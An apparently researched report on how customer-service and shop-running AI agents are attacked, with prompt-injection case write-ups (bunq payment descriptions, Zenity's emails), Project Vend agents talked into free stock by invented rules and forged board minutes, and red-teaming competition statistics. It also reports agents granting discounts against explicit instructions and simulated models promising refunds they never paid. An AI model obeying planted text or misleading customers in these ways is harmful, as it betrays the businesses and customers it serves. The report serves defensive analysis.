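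Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, said that such agents often filter inputs and outputs but have "no filter between the LLM and its tools" (SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*). The replica could both look up records and send email, the kind of combination ZwillGen's testers keep finding. Its job only required it to email the company's own employees, so limiting its email tool to their addresses would have stopped these attacks without making the service worse.

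Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical, released a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000 four days later. The rating is better evidence of the flaw's seriousness than Zenity's own account. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by an independent specialist who admits to an instinctive suspicion of security firms' reports, treats this one as serious because of Microsoft's rating.

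The fix seems to have been narrow. Microsoft did not explain it, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a filter that recognises malicious prompts. The original emails no longer work, but differently worded ones might. Zenity Labs also says that agents are unsafe even when companies build them "just right", but Zenity calls the agent in its demonstration misconfigured in an advertisement for its Copilot Studio protection. The demonstration fits the advertisement's description better, because the replica had an open mailbox and an email tool that could send messages to anyone.

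Claims about the number of exposed agents have become more alarming with retelling. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter by Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, reports that the firm found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Zenity (2025) wrote in a press release that over 3,000 such agents could reveal their internal tools. Mitchell later wrote that more than 3,500 agents were "wide open" to similar attacks. Finding an agent's address is much easier than extracting data from the agent, and many of these agents may hold nothing more sensitive than opening hours. None of the three accounts gives the number of agents that could read customer records.

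Zenity Labs advises companies to specify which email addresses can trigger an agent. A consultancy with a few hundred known clients could do that, but a shop has to accept email from strangers.

### Two cents to a bunq customer

The online bank bunq has about 20 million users in Europe and runs an assistant called Finn. According to Anthropic's promotional case study, *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, Finn handles most support tickets, and the bank resolves about 80 percent of them automatically. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw in an unnamed bunq assistant, presumably Finn. They work for Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

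In the demonstration, the attacker transferred €0.02 to the customer and put instructions to the model in the short description that anyone can add to a bank transfer. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, the software passed the records to the model, including the descriptions. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that appeared to come from the bank and asked them to log in again.

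This was dangerous even without the assistant moving any money. A phishing message gets its victim to do something for the attacker, such as typing a password into a fake login page. A bank's customer can make transfers even if the bank's bot can't, and someone with the customer's password may be able to make them too. Taking tools away from the bot therefore limits what an attacker can do through it, but doesn't stop the attacker from tricking the customer.

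Access to records also makes the deception more convincing. Someone sending an ordinary phishing email has to guess which bank the victim uses, while a message from the bank's own assistant can mention a purchase the customer made yesterday. The message also appears inside the bank's app, where customers have good reason to trust it.

When someone jailbreaks a shop's talk-only bot, the harmful answer usually goes to the person who asked for it. Pen Test Partners did not demonstrate a way into another customer's conversation with Eurostar's bot. A bank transfer provides a way in, because anyone who knows a customer's account number can use a transfer to add a line of text to that customer's records.

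bunq already had filters. Vissers and Van hamme found that a crude injection set off a detector with high confidence, while a carefully written one was hard to tell from an ordinary payment description. The filter saw the description by itself, and the danger arose only when the model read it alongside the customer's question and the other records.

The two researchers confirmed that bunq's changes solved the problem but didn't say exactly what the bank changed. One option they had discussed was to withhold payment descriptions from the model unless a question requires them. That would help, but the assistant would still have to read the descriptions when a customer asks, for example, which payment was for the March rent. Another version of the study, which doesn't name bunq, also argues for monitoring how an assistant behaves, which is the service Blue41 sells. Neither version reports an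 attack on a real customer.

A second bank's assistant had a similar weakness and more power, since it could add payees to a customer's account. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a researcher at the firm tested the new chatbot of the firm's own bank, which the article does not name. The chat window ran any program code that appeared in the bot's answers, the same fault that Pen Test Partners had found at Eurostar. The researcher got the first piece of code to run within two minutes of opening the chat.

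The researcher who broke the chatbot in two minutes was a professional who recognised a familiar web fault, and at that point the code affected only the researcher's own session. Turning this into an attack on someone else took longer, but Positive Security eventually showed that an outsider could deliver the code through an invoice that the customer uploads, or through the references of two one-cent transfers. Payment references can't contain some of the characters that such code needs, which would normally have blocked the second route, but the model reconstructed them. Once running, the code could have done anything the customer could do, except where the bank asked for a second proof of identity.

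In the demonstration with the transfers, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question because they did not want to send too many strange payments through a live banking system. A real victim would not have done that. The researchers suggest that the whole attack might fit into a single payment reference, but they did not demonstrate a version that worked without the repeated instructions.

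The bank at first thought the flaw could not affect other customers, an easy mistake if one considers only what people type into the chat. It fixed the flaw two days after the report. Pen Test Partners had warned Eurostar about this situation, in which a bot with much the same flaw has access to accounts.

### What companies paid bounties for

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, which organises such programmes, tested AI support agents and presented the results at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026. His talk was titled "Hacking Human-in-the-Loop Systems" (Ayoub, 2026, *Bug Bytes #239*). *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, without any automated scanning.

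A company normally pays a bounty only after confirming a flaw, so these payments are better evidence than a demonstration on a homemade agent. The payments don't show how often such attacks succeed, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't report how many bots they tested or how many failed. They also don't name the companies, and some of their examples seem to be illustrations rather than records of real attacks. Intigriti benefits when companies conclude that they need more bounty hunters.

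Several of the flaws concerned the sender's identity. A support agent that works by email may treat the address on a message as proof of who sent it, although a sender can forge that address. If the agent can also show billing statements or edit profiles, it may do so for an impostor even while following its instructions perfectly, much as Meta's tool sent reset links to strangers.

Others came from mismatched parsing, in which two programs interpret the same text differently. One program might read an email address to confirm who the customer is, and another might read it to find the account. If their results differ, the first can approve the attacker while the second opens someone else's record. Each program may be following its own rules correctly, so the flaw is hard to find by testing either one alone.

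The researchers also poisoned knowledge bases. Many support bots answer from an index of the company's own website, which may include a forum where anyone can comment. If the indexing software doesn't distinguish comments from official pages, the bot may treat a stranger's comment as company policy. In one of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples, a comment mentions a discount code that doesn't exist, and the bot later gives the code to customers who ask about discounts. An honest customer who bought something because of it would be in much the same position as Jake Moffatt, except that the company's mistake would have started with a comment from the public.

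De Ceukelaire also found that an attacker can sometimes mislead the employee who has to approve a bot's actions.

*Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, July 2026) covered a claim by the security company Rein Security that a series of flaws in a major retailer's live assistant could let attackers get past its security controls. The claim is hard to check because the retailer is anonymous.

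### Model, permissions or identity

The attacks using Zenity's emails and the two-cent transfer depended on the model mistaking a stranger's text for an instruction. A model that never made that mistake would still have given Tenable's researchers the card details for reservations 23 to 25 when they asked, because the agent had a tool for looking up reservations and never established whose they were. The forged senders and the mismatched parsing were also failures to establish identity.

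The $0 trip was mainly a failure of permissions. A perfect model might have followed an instruction not to change prices, if it had one, but the agent never needed to be able to change them. Zenity's replica had the same problem. The model's error started the leak, and an email tool that could send to any address completed it.

Poisoned knowledge bases are harder to classify. A comment about an imaginary discount contains no command, so a model that repeats it has not confused instructions with data, and the customer who hears about the discount may be who they say they are. The problem seems closest to a permissions failure, though the excessive permission belongs to the public, which can write to a source the bot treats as reliable.

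A company can limit what a tool can do or tie a lookup to the customer's login on its own, but it largely has to wait for its supplier to provide a model that is harder to manipulate. In the meantime it can add filters, though these don't catch everything. bunq had filters, as apparently did the bank Positive Security tested, and both sets missed attacks that the researchers had adapted to get past them.

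Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running in OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Bargury says in OWASP (2026) that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Bargury's company sells tools for controlling agents, but hundreds of contributors produced the ranking.

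OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because companies fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but another reason may be that attackers often don't need it. They can just ask for a stranger's booking if the agent hands out bookings by number, or for a reset link if the tool sends one to any address. Public databases may also miss injections that worked, since a company that finds an unexplained refund can't easily tell whether someone used prompt injection or just lied to the model.

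## A shop run by a language model: Anthropic's Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have had a Claude model run small shops in offices since spring 2025. The model sets prices, grants discounts and decides what to buy, all with real money. The project shows more clearly how customers get money out of a bot, because they made many of their attempts in shared chat channels and were happy to explain them afterwards.

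### A fridge and a thousand dollars

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the first shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The system prompt described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine, who had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

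Few support bots have this much discretion. A refund bot normally applies a price list and a returns policy, whereas Claudius had to set prices itself. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published contains no rule about discounts, so an employee who asked for one was asking Claudius to make a bad business decision rather than to break a rule.

Claudius handed out many discount codes to people who pressed for them, let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

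The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and other people then wanted metal items too. Claudius quoted them prices without first checking what the cubes would cost the shop. AI Central's *AI Runs the Store* reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month.

The same employees also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Anthropic lists this "jailbreak resistance" among its strengths, though the same report describes Claudius giving away tungsten. Developers put great effort into training models to refuse dangerous requests, but a request for 20 percent off does not resemble one, so a bot can do well on a safety test and still give away stock.

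### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that more than 500 people had used them and that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. It describes all of the agents as "very sycophantic", going to great lengths to please customers, and says they often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Andon Labs had used six models, including some from OpenAI, so the problem was not limited to Claude.

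In the most expensive example, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and offered one customer $50 of store credit at that price. A second customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent at first treated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to $50,000 of credit after the customer asked it to recalculate. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. After another $13 of orders, the customer had $48,987 left to spend.

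The customer had spelled out the terms, so no one had tricked the agent about them. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent sought guidance from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that just reminding an agent of its profit goal often worked, at least for a while.

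In another case, people actually deceived an agent by impersonating an Andon Labs employee. The agents could see only the display names of Slack users, so these people created a profile identical to the employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a MacBook, because a person still had to approve each purchase. De Ceukelaire found the same kind of identity failure in support agents, which trusted forged email senders.

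### A manager with the same weakness

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a business that did much better, with weeks of losses largely eliminated. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5, and had opened machines in New York and London. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic had not trained a model specially for the job or added defences against jailbreaks.

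Anthropic also gave Claudius a CEO, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the leniency had moved from discounts to refunds, and a full refund costs a shop more than a discount on the same item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour's management.

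The two agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they had many of the same blind spots. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, describes a typical exchange in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2026. Seymour would insist on the profit margin, Claudius would explain that this customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would allow an exception. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, suspects that two models trained as helpful assistants drift back towards that role the longer they talk to each other. A company that adds a second model to supervise its refund bot could have the same problem, particularly if the supervisor gets its information about the customer only from the bot.

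Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to procedures. It instructed Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. Anthropic also credits the research tools, better prompts and a separate agent for making custom merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Employees had also grown tired of haggling. Because these changes overlapped, Anthropic can't say how much each contributed, and its ranking is an informed judgement.

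Employees could still fool Claudius. During a vote on a name for the new CEO, one of them said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Petersson recalls that another participant claimed Tim Cook had assured him that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, and Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO, and declared that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

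### Seventy journalists

Anthropic's employees might have been unusually good at manipulating Claude, or might have lost interest by then. In mid-November 2025, the company let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of Claudius for three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The cabinet had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers to pay the price shown at the checkout.

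The first version, which ran on the older Sonnet 3.7, kept strictly to its rules while only a few people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all. The free-for-all was meant to last a day, but Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had to stop charging because it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and Claudius set every price to zero.

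Within days it had given away nearly all its stock. It had also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and the journalists got those free too. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved it or the limit did not work as described. Stern writes that the business was by then more than $1,000 in the red, while Slashdot reported in its headline that it had lost hundreds. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may account for some of the difference.

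After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, which for a while refused price cuts and special requests. Long then gave Claudius a forged document stating that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newsroom, along with fake minutes of a meeting at which the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, everything was free again.

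The newer version was probably somewhat harder to break, since doing so took forged papers, but Long had also had a week's practice. Stern does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The time needed can vary a lot between approaches. Long's Soviet story took hours, while Barry seems to have needed little more than an official-sounding demand.

The damage was so large partly because Claudius controlled the prices for everyone, and a single successful lie emptied the whole machine. A bot that wrongly approves a refund usually loses only the price of one order. Claudius's conversations with dozens of people also fed into one long history, which Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest may have overloaded the model and made it lose track of its goals. If they are right, an ordinary support bot should be less vulnerable to this problem, because it starts afresh with each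 customer. The model also had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to the public, according to Logan Graham, who leads the company's stress testers.

### Attack or agreeableness

One way to separate the two causes is to estimate what the shop would have lost if all its customers had been honest. In the first phase, it would probably still have lost most of what it did. Nobody had to deceive Claudius to get a cube below cost, and asking for a discount is normal for a customer.

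Agreeableness does not explain all of that loss either. An employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. A more eager assistant would have accepted the offer, and the $85 profit would have made up about two-fifths of the month's loss. Claudius also had poor tools for tracking its costs and customers, so some of its apparent kindness may have been the result of bad bookkeeping.

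In June, Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and in December it still only suspected this. Nobody has run the same shop with a model that lacks such training. But the Happy Hour is hard to explain any other way, because the agent had the correct figures and expressed delight at them. The discounts that agents gave against explicit instructions also suggest that they were too agreeable.

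In the newsroom, by contrast, most of the loss came from attacks. With honest customers, the first version might have lost money slowly, as it had at Anthropic, but it probably would not have set every price to zero. A less agreeable model might also have accepted the forged minutes. An agent should obey its board, so even a stern manager would have stopped charging if they believed the minutes were genuine. Claudius needed a way to check them, such as asking a person at Andon Labs. Instead it consulted Seymour, which had no more information about the board than Claudius did.

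The second phase at Anthropic supports this distinction. Better tools and procedures made Claudius reliable with people who dealt with it honestly, but people could still fool it with invented votes. A company whose bot stops giving needless discounts therefore can't assume that it now recognises lies.

An agent's balance can also fall without customers exploiting it. Since April 2026, Andon Labs has had a Claude agent called Luna run a gift shop in San Francisco with an initial $100,000. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives Luna's estimate of the monthly costs as $14,300, against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. At that rate, the shop would lose between $31,500 and $41,500 over five months. By September the fund was down to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). High costs and weak sales can therefore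 explain the loss without any manipulation.

Project Vend's customers were unusual because they had hours to spare, could watch one another succeed, and risked nothing by lying to a machine that their employer had invited them to test. Most shoppers would not write 140 messages for a free bag of chips, but some would for a PlayStation. The larger difference is in what the bot is allowed to do. A support bot that can only refund an existing order at the price paid could not repeat most of Claudius's mistakes, but it could still treat an invented company rule as real.

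### Bots that drive a harder bargain

Newer models run the shops better. Backlund says Claudius now rarely needs Seymour to stop it from quoting prices that are too low, and Observer reports that the vending business eventually became profitable. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson doubts that humans could do much better. Petersson's company builds these agents, so that opinion needs some independent support.

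Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a newer agent called Vendo. It refused to supply firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter of official approval for a request, written on hotel notepaper. This is encouraging, because forged papers had worked on Claudius six months earlier. But the journalists mostly asked for things that even the first Claudius might have refused, and Lichtenberg mentions no attempt to get a discount. Vendo did worse at ordinary work. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

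Some recent models have the opposite fault and avoid paying refunds. Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product, reasoned that every dollar mattered, and never paid. In a version where models compete, Claude Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

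Claude Opus 4.8, released between those two, behaved better but earned less, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports. Backlist quotes a post on X that gives weak resistance to adversarial agents as one reason. Petersson told Latent Space that OpenAI's recent models almost never lied or fixed prices in these tests, which suggests that a model doesn't have to either cheat its customers or let them cheat it. Instructions also matter, since the misconduct stopped when Andon Labs told models that it would score them only on ethics.

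These are simulations, so a customer who doesn't get a refund can't sue or complain to a regulator. They still suggest that a company should not try to fix an overgenerous bot just by telling it to protect profits. A support bot that behaved like Opus 5 would lose very little to false claims, but it would also keep the money of customers whose orders really had gone missing.

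## How many attempts a break takes: public red-teaming competitions

The story of Claudius and the journalists doesn't show how often their lies worked. Red-teaming competitions are better evidence, because the organiser pays people to attack AI systems and records every attempt, including the failures.

### The 2025 competition

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the largest public competition of its time from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. But the UK institute and its American counterpart helped judge the results, and several companies whose models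 broke helped pay for the prizes.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of rules and a forbidden result that participants had to bring about. One agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt included a rule never to look up anyone but the current user, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's records. The records were invented and the tools simulated. Only the prompt protected the other 99 patients, whereas a real clinic could have its software reject every patient number except the user's own. The competition therefore measured how well models keep to their rules under attack, and a service with that kind of software check could do better with the same model.

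Participants caused a policy violation in 5.7 percent of sessions when they attacked an agent directly, by typing to it, and in 27.1 percent when they attacked indirectly, by planting text in something the agent read. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, the category closest to a wrongful refund, where the rates were 4.2 percent for direct attacks and 36.8 percent for indirect ones.

Gray Swan used different scenarios for the two kinds of attack, so the indirect tasks may have been easier, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. Another possible reason is that a user who asks for something forbidden has to overcome the model's training to refuse, whereas planted text reaches an agent that is already working on a legitimate task.

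Customers of a shop's bot can mostly attack it only by the direct route, which was the harder one. A company opens the easier route when it lets the bot read emails from strangers, forum comments or, as at bunq, the descriptions on incoming payments.

### Attempts, sessions and replays

People quote very different success rates from this competition because its organisers counted in different ways. In a May 2025 summary, Gray Swan (2025) divided the number of breaks by the number of chats. The rate ranged from 1.47 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on) to 6.49 percent (Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta). The figures for all 22 models add up to 62,137 breaks in just under 1.8 million chats, which is 3.5 percent, or one in 29. Andy Zou of Gray Swan put the rate at one in 25 in a talk later that year (Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*).

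The full paper divides the number of breaks by the number of user sessions instead, which gives 12.7 percent. A participant could make several attempts in one session, so there were fewer sessions than attempts. If both calculations cover the same breaks, a session contained between three and four attempts on average. Both rates are valid, but 12.7 percent is almost four times the chance that a single attempt works.

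The paper reports that nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. This result comes from a separate experiment after the competition, which reused successful attacks and so doesn't show how quickly a newcomer would succeed. The researchers collected 4,700 attacks that had already worked, taking up to five for each combination of scenario and model, and replayed them against 19 models. A single query caused a violation in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models failed in nearly all of them.

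An attacker could match these results only by starting with a stock of proven attacks. Some attackers do, since people share methods that work, as they did on Telegram with Meta's recovery tool. Many attacks also need little adaptation. Participants had found one template that only needed the harmful request replaced, and it broke Gemini 1.5 Flash with a single message in 58 percent of the scenarios. The replay experiment is therefore a fair guide to what happens once a method has spread, but is little help in estimating how long it takes to find one.

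### The arithmetic of trying again

Even a low success rate per session can make a break likely over many sessions. If the sessions don't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5.7 percent, the competition's rate for direct attacks, the chance is about 44 percent after 10 sessions, passes 50 percent at the twelfth, and reaches about 95 percent after 50. A session can include several attempts, so ten sessions could mean 35 to 40 separate attempts.

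In practice, attempts affect one another, mainly because attackers learn. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using AI models as the attackers. An attacker had up to 15 rounds to make another model break a rule. The defending model started afresh each round, but the attacker could see how its earlier attempts had gone. In the first round, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 succeeded, and only 1 percent did on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, the attackers had beaten Opus in 7.9 percent of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5 percent and Gemini in 16.8 percent. Applying the formula to the first-round results would have predicted no breaks for Opus or GPT-5.4.

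In a smaller experiment, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that memory had just as many tries but won none of 36.

The researchers also tested a defender that remembered earlier attempts, and its losses fell from 57 percent of contests to 31 percent. A customer-service bot that treats every chat as new loses this advantage whenever a customer closes the window and starts again. A company can let its bot remember each logged-in customer's earlier attempts without mixing many people's conversations, as Claudius's history did.

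Differences in skill have the opposite effect, making the formula's estimate too high. Suppose one participant in ten succeeds in 57 percent of sessions and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 5.7 percent, but a participant picked at random has only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 50 sessions, instead of the 95 percent the formula gives. The real competition was less extreme, but skill clearly mattered. Each of the top five participants had 924 unique breaks. If a unique break means a different combination of model and scenario, of which there were at most 968, each of these five people broke almost all of them.

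Some targets are also harder to break than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injections, one attempt against that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent and a hundred attempts 63 percent. The formula comes close for ten attempts, at 38 percent, but gives 99 percent for a hundred. Most likely, some targets broke easily while others resisted nearly every attempt, so most of the later attempts were made against targets that were not going to break.

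The formula therefore probably overestimates the danger from a typical customer who keeps trying and underestimates the danger from a patient attacker who changes approach after each refusal. A company that knows only the average success rate of attacks on its bot can't tell which of the two it is facing.

### Stronger models in 2026

Gray Swan published the results of another competition in March 2026, this time only for indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. This contest was harder than the previous year's because an attack normally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

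Attackers broke every model at least once, but CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, also stresses how sharply the models differed. Attackers succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least once in every scenario that counted towards the results. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts and in only 13 of 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, an average of more than 300 per scenario, so they put a fair amount of effort into the 24 scenarios where they never succeeded.

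Participants could read the conversation their text would be inserted into, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would normally lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The most successful technique was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models recognise reasoning by its style and not by its label. However, most of the models had their real reasoning switched off, and the technique may work less well when it is on.

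In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the lead researcher argues that even a 0.5 percent success rate is serious, because an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. But that rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and most of what a shop's bot reads is not an attack. If the bot receives 5,000 emails a day and ten of them contain skilled attacks, one attack will succeed about every 20 days. A company might accept a $60 loss that often, but not a stranger getting into someone's account.

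The competition's attackers also had only one turn, while a customer can keep talking. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models for the technology company Cisco with both single prompts and attacks over several turns. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74 percent of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 24.68 percent of the longer attacks. The figures were 2.19 and 11.16 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.10 and 73.35 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

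Amazon's three Nova models did much better against the longer attacks than against the single prompts, so longer conversations don't always make a model easier to manipulate. The two tests also used different kinds of attack, so the difference between the scores does not come only from the number of turns. Conley and Chang tested the models without a company's system prompt or filters, and much of what they asked for was harmful content such as hate speech. Their results are a good reason to test a customer-service bot with whole conversations, but they don't show how often such a bot would pay out money.

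OpenAI's own tests show large improvements against direct attacks, the kind a customer would type. The company tests its models with injections written by an automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 percent of its indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the next model failed against 0.01 percent of direct attacks and 0.21 percent of indirect ones. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a thousand independent attempts would have less than a 10 percent chance of producing even one success.

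These figures probably make the model look more secure than it is, because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, and the model may have learned that attacker's habits. OpenAI's card includes an outside check by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its competitions. Within 15 attempts per scenario, Astra broke 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's own rate for indirect attacks, the formula would give about 3 percent. Astra did far better than its predecessor on both tests, but attacks devised by people seem to be harder for it to resist than OpenAI's automated ones.

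Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But a model's vulnerability depends heavily on the job it is doing. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked as a coding agent in a restricted environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A customer-service bot does neither job, so a company can't simply look up its bot's risk in the model's published results.

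Google's models have improved too, although the outside evidence is about older versions. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

A company also can't rely on a model's size or general ability to predict how well it resists manipulation. Within the Claude family, the larger models resisted better in the 2026 competition. In Cisco's longer attacks, however, GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. Across developers, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between ability and resistance, and thought that how a developer trains its models matters more.

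### Six thousand failed emails

In a public challenge that ended in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from an AI assistant by email, and all of them failed (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). Fernando Irarrázaval had put the secrets in a test installation of the assistant, OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6. A few lines of instructions told it never to reveal the secrets or run commands because of an email. Irarrázaval spent $500 on tokens, and Google suspended the account because so many emails were arriving.

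If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, because at that rate 6,000 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But the rate could still be 0.02 percent, and then another 6,000 attempts would have a 70 percent chance of at least one success.

The limit also applies only to attackers like these, who sent three emails each on average and so had little chance to learn from refusals. Katherine Long sent Claudius more than 140 messages before it announced its free-for-all. Jain and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.6, in a scenario where it had to protect a password from an attacker with up to 15 rounds, and it lost 30 of 60 contests. In one, it refused a direct request for the password but then included the password in a technical explanation. The scenario and instructions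 differed from Irarrázaval's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a model's success at keeping one secret is little guarantee that it will keep another.

The failed emails show that a current model with short, clear instructions can withstand a large crowd trying familiar tricks, which many models in the 2025 competition could not have done. Willison takes the failures as a sign that developers' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

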